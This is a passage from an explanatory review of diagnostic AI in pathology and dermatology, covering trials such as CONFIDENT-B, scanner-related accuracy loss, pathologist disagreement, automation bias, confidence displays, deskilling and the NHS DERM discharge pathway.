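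*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on CONFIDENT-B, a trial of whether software could reduce the need for this stain. The trial covered 190 specimens at University Medical Center Utrecht, where the laboratory switched between working with and without the software every two weeks. In the weeks it was used, the software, made by the Danish company Visiopharm, outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow before the pathologist opened the slides. In both groups, the laboratory still stained every specimen in which the pathologist found no metastases, which protected patients and supplied the reference standard.

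| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | 100 | 90 |
| Specimens with tumour cells | 25 | 34 |
| Found without the special stain | 15 (60.0%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Found only with the special stain | 10 (40.0%) | 15 (44.1%) |
| Average stain cost per positive specimen | €85 | €110 |
| Average reading time, before any special stain | 3 min 41 s | 6 min 4 s |

According to the abstract, pathologists with the software had a 32% lower risk of needing the stain to find a metastasis. The raw difference, 40.0% with the software against 44.1% without it, is much smaller and could easily be due to chance. The 32% appears only after adjustment for the size of the metastases. Some adjustment was reasonable, because the software group happened to have more specimens with only isolated tumour cells, which pathologists rarely find without the stain. But the adjusted result is based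 on very few cases. For micrometastases, which are up to 2 mm across, pathologists needed the stain in 2 of 10 cases with the software and 7 of 14 without it.

The time saving is also uncertain. A researcher with a stopwatch timed only 27 readings, 23 of them by the same pathologist. The pathologists knew that the stain would follow if they found nothing, and Van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists might read more carefully, and presumably more slowly, without that backup.

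The software saved an estimated €3,000 in stains during the trial. That estimate excludes the price of the software, which Utrecht bought as part of a larger package. Companies suggested €1 to €3 per image as a reasonable price. At that rate, analysing the roughly 950 slides in the trial would have cost between €950 and €2,800, nearly the whole saving at the upper end.

Larger savings would require the laboratory to stop staining some specimens in which neither the pathologist nor the software finds tumour cells. Staining also showed none in 129 of the 154 specimens that Utrecht stained. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose keeping the stain only for patients who had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery, because isolated tumour cells affect treatment only in that group. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 under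 the current rule.

The risk is that a micrometastasis, which usually does affect treatment, would go unnoticed. Across both groups, the software marked 23 of 24 micrometastases. The one it missed lay in tissue burnt by the surgeon's instrument and was visible only on the stained slides. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. Pathologists can also overlook a micrometastasis that the software has marked. This happened in one case, where the outline was yellow and orange, the colours for lower suspicion. Each slide had about ten marks on average, most of them false alarms.

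Other studies have tested the same software on other nodes. *AI for pathologists* used 172 lymph-node slides but excluded those with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or an uncertain diagnosis, so its test probably did not include burnt tissue like that in Utrecht. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* tried the program on a cancer its developers had not designed it for. The program found all the clinically relevant metastases visible on ordinary slides, but it produced a median of 128 marks per case. At two seconds a mark, a pathologist would need more than four minutes to check them, longer than the average assisted reading in Utrecht. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* describes CONFIDENT-P, a companion trial that the Utrecht laboratory set up for tumour detection in prostate cancer.

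Software may help more when pathologists are in a hurry. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* (2020), Song, Zou and colleagues had 12 trainees diagnose 100 stomach slides, once with a one-hour limit and once without. The limit lowered sensitivity by 16 percentage points among trainees who read the slides on a screen without software. Results varied less in the group with software. Each group had only a few trainees, and the time limit allowed an average of 36 seconds per slide.

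### Before a laboratory test: predicting EGFR mutations

Some software looks for things that a pathologist can't see, such as a mutation in the EGFR gene. Some lung cancers have this mutation, and doctors need to know which ones do because certain drugs work against them. Sequencing the tumour's genes is the most accurate test. A rapid test is less accurate and uses up tissue that the laboratory may need for sequencing.

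Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained software to predict the mutation from an ordinary stained slide. (Gabriele Campanella also led the 2019 study of training with one label per slide.) They assembled 8,461 slides from several countries and adapted a publicly available foundation model to the task. The software's area under the curve was 0.847 on slides from their own centre and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere.

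The team then ran a silent trial. The software analysed new cases as they arrived in the laboratory, but doctors did not see its predictions and treated patients as usual. The area under the curve was 0.890. The silent trial included only samples from the original tumours, while the earlier tests also included metastases, so this result was not necessarily an improvement on the earlier ones.

A silent trial shows whether software works on current patients, with the laboratory's own stains and scanners and without anyone choosing the slides afterwards. It can also reveal practical failures, such as images that arrive too late to be useful, without putting patients at risk. But it can't show what doctors would do with the predictions. They might trust a wrong one, or order the rapid test anyway because they don't trust the software.

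According to the abstract, the software reduced the number of rapid tests by up to 43% at the same accuracy. Since the trial was silent, this is the share of tests that doctors could have skipped. A laboratory could, for example, set two thresholds, accept the software's answer for scores above the upper one or below the lower one, and test the patients in between. The saving would then depend on where the laboratory set the thresholds and how many errors it accepted.

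A pathologist could not correct these errors by looking at the slide again, because an EGFR mutation isn't visible in the cells. Sequencing can reveal them later if the laboratory still does it and somebody compares the results.

### Testing software on a laboratory's own slides

Like the 2019 prostate network, other programs can lose accuracy on unfamiliar scanners and stains. Song and colleagues tested their program for three months on 3,212 slides from everyday work at a Beijing hospital, using three models of scanner. On one scanner, the area under the curve was only 1.3 percentage points lower than on the scanner used in training, but specificity was 21 points lower. Sensitivity was the same. The program still ranked slides almost as well, but many more benign slides scored above the threshold. That would mean 210 more false alarms per 1,000 benign slides.

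The software performed much better on slides from two other hospitals when the team scanned them on the original model of scanner. Specificity was 93.7% at one hospital and 96.8% at the other. In this study, changing the scanner mattered more than changing the laboratory that prepared the tissue.

Even scanners of the same model can give different results. When Paige tested its software for the FDA with three scanners of one model, the software flagged all 35 cancer slides with each scanner but cleared only 30 of 36 benign slides with all three. In the test of the software alone, specificity was 96.7% on slides from the company's main site and 91.9% on slides from 217 outside sites. The reasons included blur and pen marks.

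One remedy is to adjust the software to the new laboratory before using it. Pantanowitz and colleagues did this in 2020 when they validated Ibex's prostate software, using some slides from an outside laboratory for calibration and others for the test. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* reports that the Ibex software had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.3% on the outside slides. The same paper argues that such figures can't show how the software would perform in a new laboratory without calibration, and its own team froze their program's settings before the study began.

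Pantanowitz and colleagues' result is useful to a hospital that will calibrate the software before using it. A hospital that buys a locked product, such as the version of Paige Prostate that the FDA authorised, needs a test with frozen settings.

Before switching from microscope to screen, pathologists already have to show that their reports from the two are equivalent, according to *Digital Pathology for Reporting Histopathology Samples Including Cancer Screening Samples*. Sevim and colleagues report that the College of American Pathologists recommends testing at least 60 cases, with more than 95% agreement. A set of that size can reveal a badly adjusted scanner, but it is too small to measure how often software misses cancer. If 12 of the 60 cases were cancers and the software found all 12, its true sensitivity could still be about 74%.

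A laboratory that wants a better estimate can run the software on several hundred of its own archived cancers, including the rare types and the smallest tumours. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that other laboratories send a series of digital slides to Utrecht, which already runs the Visiopharm program, before deciding whether to buy it. A laboratory should repeat at least part of the test after changing its stain or the software version, as it would for a new scanner.

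Recent validation studies vary in how well they cover these differences. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* is a protocol for testing prostate software on patients, laboratories and scanners not used in its development, with a clinical trial to follow. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, used one model of scanner for both training and testing. Their slides came from Indian hospitals that stain by hand, so the colour varied much more than in slides from an automated laboratory. The software found cancer on all 109 malignant slides, but only four of these had cancer of the lowest grade, so the study provides little evidence on whether it would find the small, low-grade tumours that pathologists missed at Maccabi.

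### When pathologists disagree

All these tests need a reference standard, and pathologists don't always agree on the diagnosis. When Sandbank and colleagues tested the breast software on 436 cases, the study pathologists disagreed on 58, or 13.3%. In four of these, one pathologist saw invasive cancer and the other saw benign tissue. A third specialist reviewed all 58, and in six cases the pathologists could settle the diagnosis only by looking through a shared microscope.

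The sentinel nodes in Utrecht seem a clearer case because the special stain shows tumour cells, but pathologists still have to interpret and measure the staining. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues cite a Dutch review of almost 3,000 such specimens in which a central panel changed the recorded lymph node stage in 24% of cases, mostly to a higher stage. Even with five levels and five stained sections per block, a laboratory examines only about 10% of the node.

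Grading is harder still, because no stain shows the grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal its glands look, and the grade helps doctors decide whether a man needs treatment. Saraf and colleagues cite a study in which a central review fully agreed with the original report on only 72% of 96 biopsies.

Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

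kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two pathologists agree on 70% of slides and would agree on 25% by chance, their kappa is 0.60. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and grading of prostate cancer in biopsies* (2020), the software's average kappa with a panel of expert pathologists was 0.62, while the experts' own averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The software's agreement with the panel was about the same as that of the lower-scoring experts.

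Disagreement between pathologists limits how accurate any software can appear. If two equally skilled pathologists agree on 72% of biopsies, a program that copied the first one perfectly would still be scored as wrong on 28% when the second supplied the reference standard. A panel's consensus is a better standard, but panel members can share a bias.

In Saraf and colleagues' test, the software gave exactly the same grade as two specialists on 57 of 109 malignant slides. When it differed, it more often chose a higher grade, perhaps partly because of its training labels. To avoid missing cancers, the annotators had labelled some precancerous and doubtful growths as low-grade cancer. They had also given a higher-grade label to one type of growth that pathologists report separately. A pathologist who accepted the software's grade without checking it could push some men towards treatment they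 don't need.

### How many laboratories use it

Software can analyse only slides that a laboratory has scanned, and many laboratories still work mainly with glass slides. Sevim and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the College of American Pathologists that about 10% of US laboratories had adopted digital pathology. In a 2023 international survey of 127 laboratories, 57% had adopted it, but that figure includes laboratories that scanned slides only for research, and laboratories already interested in scanning may have been more likely to reply. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues put the share in the Netherlands at about half.

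These figures are an upper limit on the use of diagnostic software, because a laboratory can scan its slides without using such software. The US share has probably grown since 2024, but unless it has increased several times over, most American pathologists still diagnose without software in 2026. Sevim and colleagues report that adoption is faster in high-income countries and that shortages of money, equipment and staff slow it elsewhere.

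Cost is a large part of the problem. A laboratory has to pay for scanners, storage and software, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues note that many countries offer no specific payment for using AI in pathology. The savings may go to someone else, such as a hospital that avoids an unnecessary treatment. Established routines can also be an obstacle. Of 16 Dutch laboratories that answered the Utrecht team's survey, 12 always stained sentinel nodes before a pathologist looked at them. Software could save these laboratories more stains than it saved in Utrecht, but only if they waited for its result before staining.

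### Leaving benign slides to the software

In all the systems above, a pathologist still reads every slide, so the software can save only part of her time. Campanella's 2019 team and the 2020 prostate study both suggest that software could reduce the workload further by leaving pathologists fewer benign biopsies to assess. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues oppose using software without supervision in cancer diagnosis, partly because of the legal and ethical consequences of a wrong result.

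Paige Prostate's results give an idea of the trade-off, although its label does not allow this use. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 prostate slides, 200 of them with cancer. At the rates in the FDA's test of the software alone, the software would clear about 750 benign slides and about six with cancer. Pathologists would have about three-quarters fewer slides to read, but nobody would look at those six cancer slides.

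Six is probably too high for ordinary work, because about half of the cancers in that test were tiny, and another biopsy from the same man might reveal his disease. The 16 pathologists in the reader study, working without software, called 10.5% of the cancer slides benign, which would be 21 out of 200. But they read different slides and could not order the stains they would normally use when in doubt.

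A laboratory could test the idea without risk to patients by having pathologists continue to read every slide while the software records which ones it would have cleared. This avoids the problem dermatologists face, because checking a cleared slide takes a pathologist a few minutes and doesn't require another biopsy. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared slides contained cancer, the laboratory would need about 3,000 cleared slides with no missed cancers.

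## Whether doctors catch the software's errors

A pathologist who still reads every slide can overrule the software when it is wrong, but only if she notices the error and trusts her own judgement over the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement, makes her less likely to overrule it. The opposite problem is under-reliance, in which a doctor who distrusts the software rejects advice that would have corrected her mistakes.

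### How accurate the advice has to be

Let p be the software's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. A doctor who sees its advice will then have an accuracy of:

assisted accuracy = p × accuracy when the advice is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when the advice is wrong

The advice helps overall only if this is higher than the doctor's accuracy alone, which requires:

p > (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

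In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) measured every input to the formula. Eleven pathologists at Stanford classified 80 slides of liver cancer as one of two types. The type matters because a liver transplant is often an option for one and often ruled out for the other. Each pathologist read every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with a program that gave a heatmap and a probability for each type.

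On the hardest slides, those with grade 3 tumours, the pathologists were right 76% of the time alone, 94.7% with right advice and 31.0% with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy is therefore:

(0.76 − 0.310) ÷ (0.947 − 0.310) ≈ 0.71

On the easier slides, the three figures were 91.7%, 98.2% and 65.4%, which put the break-even accuracy at 80%. The break-even accuracy is higher here because the pathologists made few errors on their own, so correct advice could help only a little.

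The program's overall accuracy was 84.2%, which looks well above both thresholds, but it was much less accurate on the hard slides. The counts below follow from the accuracies, confidence intervals and totals that Kiani and colleagues published.

| Correct diagnoses | Hard slides (110 readings) | Easier slides (770 readings) | All (880 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 75 (68.2%) | 666 (86.5%) | 741 (84.2%) |
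| Pathologists alone | 84 (76.4%) | 706 (91.7%) | 790 (89.8%) |
| Pathologists with advice | 82 (74.5%) | 722 (93.8%) | 804 (91.4%) |

On the hard slides, the software was slightly below the break-even accuracy, and the pathologists made two fewer correct diagnoses with it than without it. On the easier slides, they made 16 more. The overall gain of 14 was not statistically significant. A laboratory that wants help with its most difficult cases therefore needs to know the software's accuracy on those cases, since software that helps on average can still reduce the number of correct diagnoses on hard ones.

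In the same counts, the software was wrong in 139 of the assisted readings, and the pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 79 of them, or 57%. They also overruled correct advice 16 times. Their review therefore raised the number of correct diagnoses from the software's 741 to 804. This was a large improvement, much larger than the one the pathologists gained from using the software.

The pathologists' accuracy was only 57% when the software was wrong, mostly because of its advice and partly because those cases were somewhat harder. Each pathologist read every slide with and without advice, so Kiani and colleagues could compare the same cases. Wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of the odds without it. That ratio implies that the pathologists would have diagnosed roughly four out of five of these cases correctly on their own, which is lower than their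 usual accuracy.

The images that software and doctors get wrong can overlap much more. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network on dermoscopic images. They then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 images that all five networks had misclassified and 80 that all five had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the correctly classified images and 0.08, barely better than chance, on the misclassified ones. They also agreed less with one another on these. Some of the images were blurred, and if a recorded diagnosis was wrong, both the networks and the dermatologists would have appeared mistaken. Even so, expert review would have corrected few of the networks' errors, although the dermatologists had seen no misleading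 advice.

This makes it risky to put a new program's accuracy into the formula without updating the other figures. A better program makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be on slides that pathologists also misread.

### Wrong advice about skin and tissue

In their online experiment, Tschandl and Rinner's team also gave readers deliberately faulty advice. It misled doctors at every level of experience, including experts. The readers had no way of knowing that the quality of the advice had changed. A clinic whose software starts to fail after a change of camera is in the same position.

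*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from an earlier dermatology experiment in which people gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. This drop is much smaller than in the liver experiment, but the participants were already wrong on about half of these cases before they saw the advice, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

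*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of individual errors in pathology. Eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies from the larynx, with and without software that classified each as normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. Most were already certified, and three specialised in head and neck pathology. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer. No special stain separates these diagnoses, so the pathologists could not order one to settle a disagreement with the software.

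The software missed six of the 39 cancers. Eight pathologists each reviewed those six cases, and they caught the cancer in 29 of the 48 readings, or 60%. This is close to the 57% in the liver experiment.

The software was not to blame for all 19, because the pathologist had found the cancer in only five of them when reading the slide alone. The other 14 were probably too difficult for that pathologist with or without advice, because the tissue was crushed, cut at an awkward angle or covered by a normal surface. Overall, the pathologists missed fewer cancers with the software (35 of 312, compared with about 54 without it), but it could still harm a patient whose cancer they would otherwise have found.

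Experience affected how serious the errors were. When the software missed a cancer, one specialist accepted its diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia, and another changed its diagnosis from low-grade to high-grade dysplasia. Both were wrong, but their errors were less dangerous than those of two less experienced pathologists, who accepted the software's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue.

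Software can also mislead doctors by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammography examinations. Their median sensitivity for cancers the software missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more software errors than usual, but the result is worrying for any review of cases that software has cleared. For example, the second readers who can overturn DERM's discharges look at lesions that the program has already classified as harmless.

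### Time pressure and seniority

Pathologists often work quickly. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether haste makes automation bias worse. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with software. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half the images.

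Some genetic tests are reliable only if enough of the cells in a sample come from the tumour. The team therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true proportion, because 25% is the minimum for one common sequencing method. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above 25%, the test may miss a mutation.

In 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the software's side of the cutoff 67 times. These switches corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. By this measure, following the software did slightly more harm than good. The experts' average error in percentage points still fell, because the software often brought an estimate closer to the truth without moving it across the cutoff.

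The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the software was right, so the experts must have followed wrong advice in a larger share of the cases where they received it. But the software may not have caused all 38 errors. An expert who repeats a difficult estimate after two weeks may get it wrong the second time even without advice, and the experiment had no second unassisted round to measure how often that happens.

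There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average size rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure. With so few errors, this is weak evidence, though it fits the team's other finding that the experts relied more on the software when they were short of time.

A longer analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimated how much weight the experts gave to the software. Their final answers followed this pattern, apart from a constant:

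final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × software's estimate

When the software's estimate was ten points too high, the expert's final answer tended to be 4.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. An expert who would have answered 22% would instead answer about 26% and cross the threshold. This is anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a person's answer towards it even when she doesn't accept it. With the countdown, the weight experts gave the software's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They gave inaccurate advice less weight than accurate advice, but never ignored it completely.

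More experienced experts relied on the software less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The least and most experienced groups differed by about 0.18, so experts with more than 15 years' experience still gave the software considerable weight.

Very experienced radiologists catch more of the software's errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss more than half. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5%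 for very experienced readers. In practice, the software would be wrong less often, and the radiologists would know that a real patient depended on the answer.

### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists decided whether lesions needed a biopsy, received advice that was right 83.3% of the time and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.2%, a gain of about six points. If they had always followed the advice, they would have gained more than 15. The dermatologists in this comparison believed the advice came from other people. Results were similar when they believed it came from AI, so a general distrust of machines doesn't explain why they rejected it.

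Liu found the same problem in the reanalysed dermatology data. When participants' first answers were wrong and the advice was right, they corrected the error only about 10% of the time on average. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment were also reluctant to follow advice that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the advice was right.

This caution can lead to more missed cancers than automation bias does. In the larynx experiment, pathologists diagnosed high-grade dysplasia in 15 readings where the software had correctly identified cancer, although the software's confidence was high in 12 of them. That is three times the five cancers that pathologists found alone but then missed with the software. The 15 errors were less serious, because high-grade dysplasia is the diagnosis closest to cancer and the boundary between the two is partly a matter of judgement.

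A doctor's review makes diagnoses more accurate than the software alone only if she corrects more errors than she adds by overruling it. The liver pathologists corrected 79 errors and mistakenly rejected 16 correct results. In a reader study by Yan and colleagues, 41 clinicians who used PanDerm had an accuracy of 0.80, while PanDerm alone had 0.81, so the clinicians added about as many errors as they corrected. Such clinicians may still be useful if they catch the more dangerous errors, but average accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

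Telling doctors to be more sceptical is therefore a poor solution. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, non-experts judged works of art, and those who were best at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. A good safeguard has to help doctors tell right advice from wrong, and anyone testing it should measure both how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

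### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the advice

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's result does not protect the final diagnosis, though it is a common proposal and pathologists already do this with Paige Prostate. In the tests of wrong advice by Tschandl and Rinner's team and in the data that Liu reanalysed, people gave their own answer first, and the advice still led some of them to abandon it.

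Few experiments have compared the two orders directly. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested a system based on a language model. Some physicians received its input after their own reasoning and others during it. Accuracy rose substantially in both arrangements, but physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion. The experiment did not involve image classifiers, so it is weak evidence on whether the order would matter for a dermatologist looking at a score.

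Recording a diagnosis first also does not help when the doctor and the software make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analysed the tumour-cell experiment for this false confirmation. When the software's estimate was close to an expert's own wrong estimate, the expert was more likely to go along with it and felt more confident. Time pressure weakened this effect, although it increased reliance on the software overall. The paper cites a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no physician reconsidered a wrong diagnosis after AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

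Systems like Maccabi's have the same weakness, since they give no alert when the doctor and the software make the same error. Recording the doctor's first diagnosis is still useful for monitoring, because the hospital can count how often doctors change their minds and, once the biopsy or a second opinion is available, how often they were right to do so.

An alternative to showing doctors the software's result is to collect the doctor's and the software's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy, and its data include biopsy decisions by dermatologists. The doctor can't be swayed by a score she never sees, but she would also lose the chance to examine the spot the software marked. Somebody would also have to decide who is responsible when the doctor disagrees with the rule's diagnosis.

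The software could also show its advice only when doctors ask for it. Liu cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues in which misleading advice had less influence on people who had requested it than on people who received it automatically. Giving advice only on request might reduce anchoring in routine cases, but a doctor who is confidently wrong would have no reason to ask.

### Showing uncertainty

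If software can identify its doubtful cases, it could warn doctors to be most careful with them. The larynx software identified its doubtful cases fairly well. It showed a confidence score and a label of "high" or "low" with each prediction, and all six of the cancers it missed had low confidence.

The less experienced pathologists disregarded the warning and followed the wrong predictions. They had received a written guide and a tutorial by video call, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that explaining the score was not enough. They suggest a more prominent warning, such as a pop-up, but did not test one. Pop-ups would also appear in many cases where the software was right, and pathologists might learn to dismiss them.

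The confidence scores may have helped pathologists decide when to trust the software. With assistance, their average agreement with the reference diagnosis rose from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence cases but stayed at about 0.53 on low-confidence cases. But all the assisted readings included both the score and the prediction, so the experiment could not separate their effects. High-confidence predictions were probably also more accurate, which would produce the same pattern even if pathologists ignored the score.

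A confidence score would not have flagged every error in this experiment. The software misdiagnosed three cases of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three.

### Heatmaps and explanations

Heatmaps are the most familiar way to try to show how software reaches its answers. The pathologists in the liver and larynx experiments had heatmaps, and those in the tumour-cell experiment saw the detected cells and example images meant to explain the estimate. Wrong advice still misled some of the pathologists in all three experiments. None of the experiments gave a group the same advice without the visual aids, so the aids may have prevented some errors, though clearly not enough.

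Chanda and colleagues tested melanoma software that explains its diagnoses with the sort of reasons a dermatologist would give, instead of only colouring part of the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that these explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the software and confidence in their own diagnoses. That is an improvement only if dermatologists become more trusting when the software is right. In the tumour-cell experiment, the experts who felt more confident during the assisted round also relied more on the software.

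The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that 76 dermatologists had higher balanced accuracy when they saw explanations with the software's predictions than when they saw predictions alone (P = 0.013). Experience made no clear difference to how much they improved. This is the best evidence here that explanations can help dermatologists, but the improvement could come entirely from accepting more correct advice. Showing that explanations help doctors catch errors would require a separate analysis of the cases where the software was wrong.

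Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report that language models made physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on the models when they should not have. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite a study of mammography in which more explanation did not reduce over-reliance. An explanation is most useful when the doctor can check it, which is not possible if the software marked nothing.

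### Training doctors on the software's failures

Doctors might catch more errors if they knew which errors to expect. Before pathologists start using the software, their laboratory could show them cancers it has missed, such as those beneath a normal surface in the larynx experiment. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recommend better training but did not test it. Their set contained few misleading cases, so pathologists who read the set again might have remembered the answers rather than become better at spotting errors. The researchers propose following pathologists from early training into their first years of practice.

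Sánchez describes a randomised trial outside these specialties of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with access to a language model. For half the physicians, the model's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect them from these errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

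In one of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made participants better at assessing their own performance, but their accuracy on the difficult cases stayed the same. A hospital that trains its doctors should therefore test them afterwards on cases where the software is wrong, rather than rely on a questionnaire about how well they understand its limits.

### Whether doctors lose skill

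All these safeguards depend on doctors being able to recognise disease without the software. If they practise this less often, they may become worse at it, a decline researchers call deskilling. A dermatologist's weaker skills would matter most when the software failed, because she would then be the only remaining check.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen during the examination. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

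| | Examinations without software | Adenomas found in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software's introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the software's introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), possibly because the endoscopists had become used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off.

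The study can't establish that using the software caused the decline in detection. It did not randomly assign endoscopists to use the software, and it had no comparison group that continued without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors chose to use the software only for certain kinds of patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a lower detection rate, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or disappear after some practice without the software.

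No comparable study seems to exist for skin lesions or tissue slides. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies, in any specialty, of how doctors perform without AI after having used it, and found only the colonoscopy study. The search was not exhaustive, and a single author chose the studies, so it could have missed one. The experiments with pathologists described above were too short to detect a loss of skill.

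The colonoscopy result may not apply to these specialties. An endoscopist has to find a growth while the camera is moving, whereas a dermatologist usually has a still image and a pathologist can return to the slide. The risk may also depend on how a clinic uses the software. Pathologists still practise searching for cancer if they read the whole slide before turning on the software, but not if they go straight to the spots it marks. Clinicians can also learn from software, as Tschandl and Rinner's medical students did.

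A pathology department could measure this cheaply. Before introducing the software, it could have its pathologists read archived slides without assistance, then repeat the test each year with new slides of similar difficulty. Sánchez proposes such audits, along with tracking how often doctors overrule the software, but presents both as ideas that still need testing. Dermatologists could do the same with photographs of lesions that have already been biopsied. Comparing the results with those of colleagues who had not yet started using the software would make them much easier to interpret than a before-and-after comparison alone.

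## Discharging patients without a doctor's review in the English NHS

In the experiments on wrong advice, a doctor reviewed every case and could overrule the software. Some English hospitals have dropped this review for skin lesions judged benign by DERM, a classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics.

### From the referral to the letter

Suppose a GP refers the patient with the irregular mole to one of these hospitals. The first appointment is with a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer, who asks for consent, records the patient's history and photographs the mole with a smartphone, including one picture through a dermoscopic lens. DERM analyses only the dermoscopic picture, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022). It therefore has no information about a change in the mole's size, which counts for two points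 on the GP's checklist.

The person who photographs the mole also decides whether DERM may assess it. Thomas and colleagues (2023), who studied DERM at NHS trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk, list the exclusions. DERM is for adults with no more than three suspicious lesions. It can't be used under a nail, on a palm or sole, or on the genitals or mucous membranes. Hair, tattoos or scars over the lesion also rule it out, as do open ulcers, an earlier biopsy or a lesion too wide for the 15 mm lens. NICE reports that about 25% of lesions were ineligible in the company's NHS data. Patients with ineligible lesions go to a dermatologist.

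DERM puts each eligible lesion into one of seven categories. Three are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Three are early, precancerous or doubtful growths: intraepidermal carcinoma (Bowen's disease), actinic keratosis and atypical moles. The seventh is "benign". DERM reports the most severe diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses. A patient can be discharged only if DERM has assessed all of their lesions and classified every one as benign. Otherwise, a hospital dermatologist reviews the photographs and the history.

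The algorithm does not change as it processes new patients. The company improves it by releasing new versions. The two trusts switched from version A to version B, as Thomas and colleagues call them, in April 2022.

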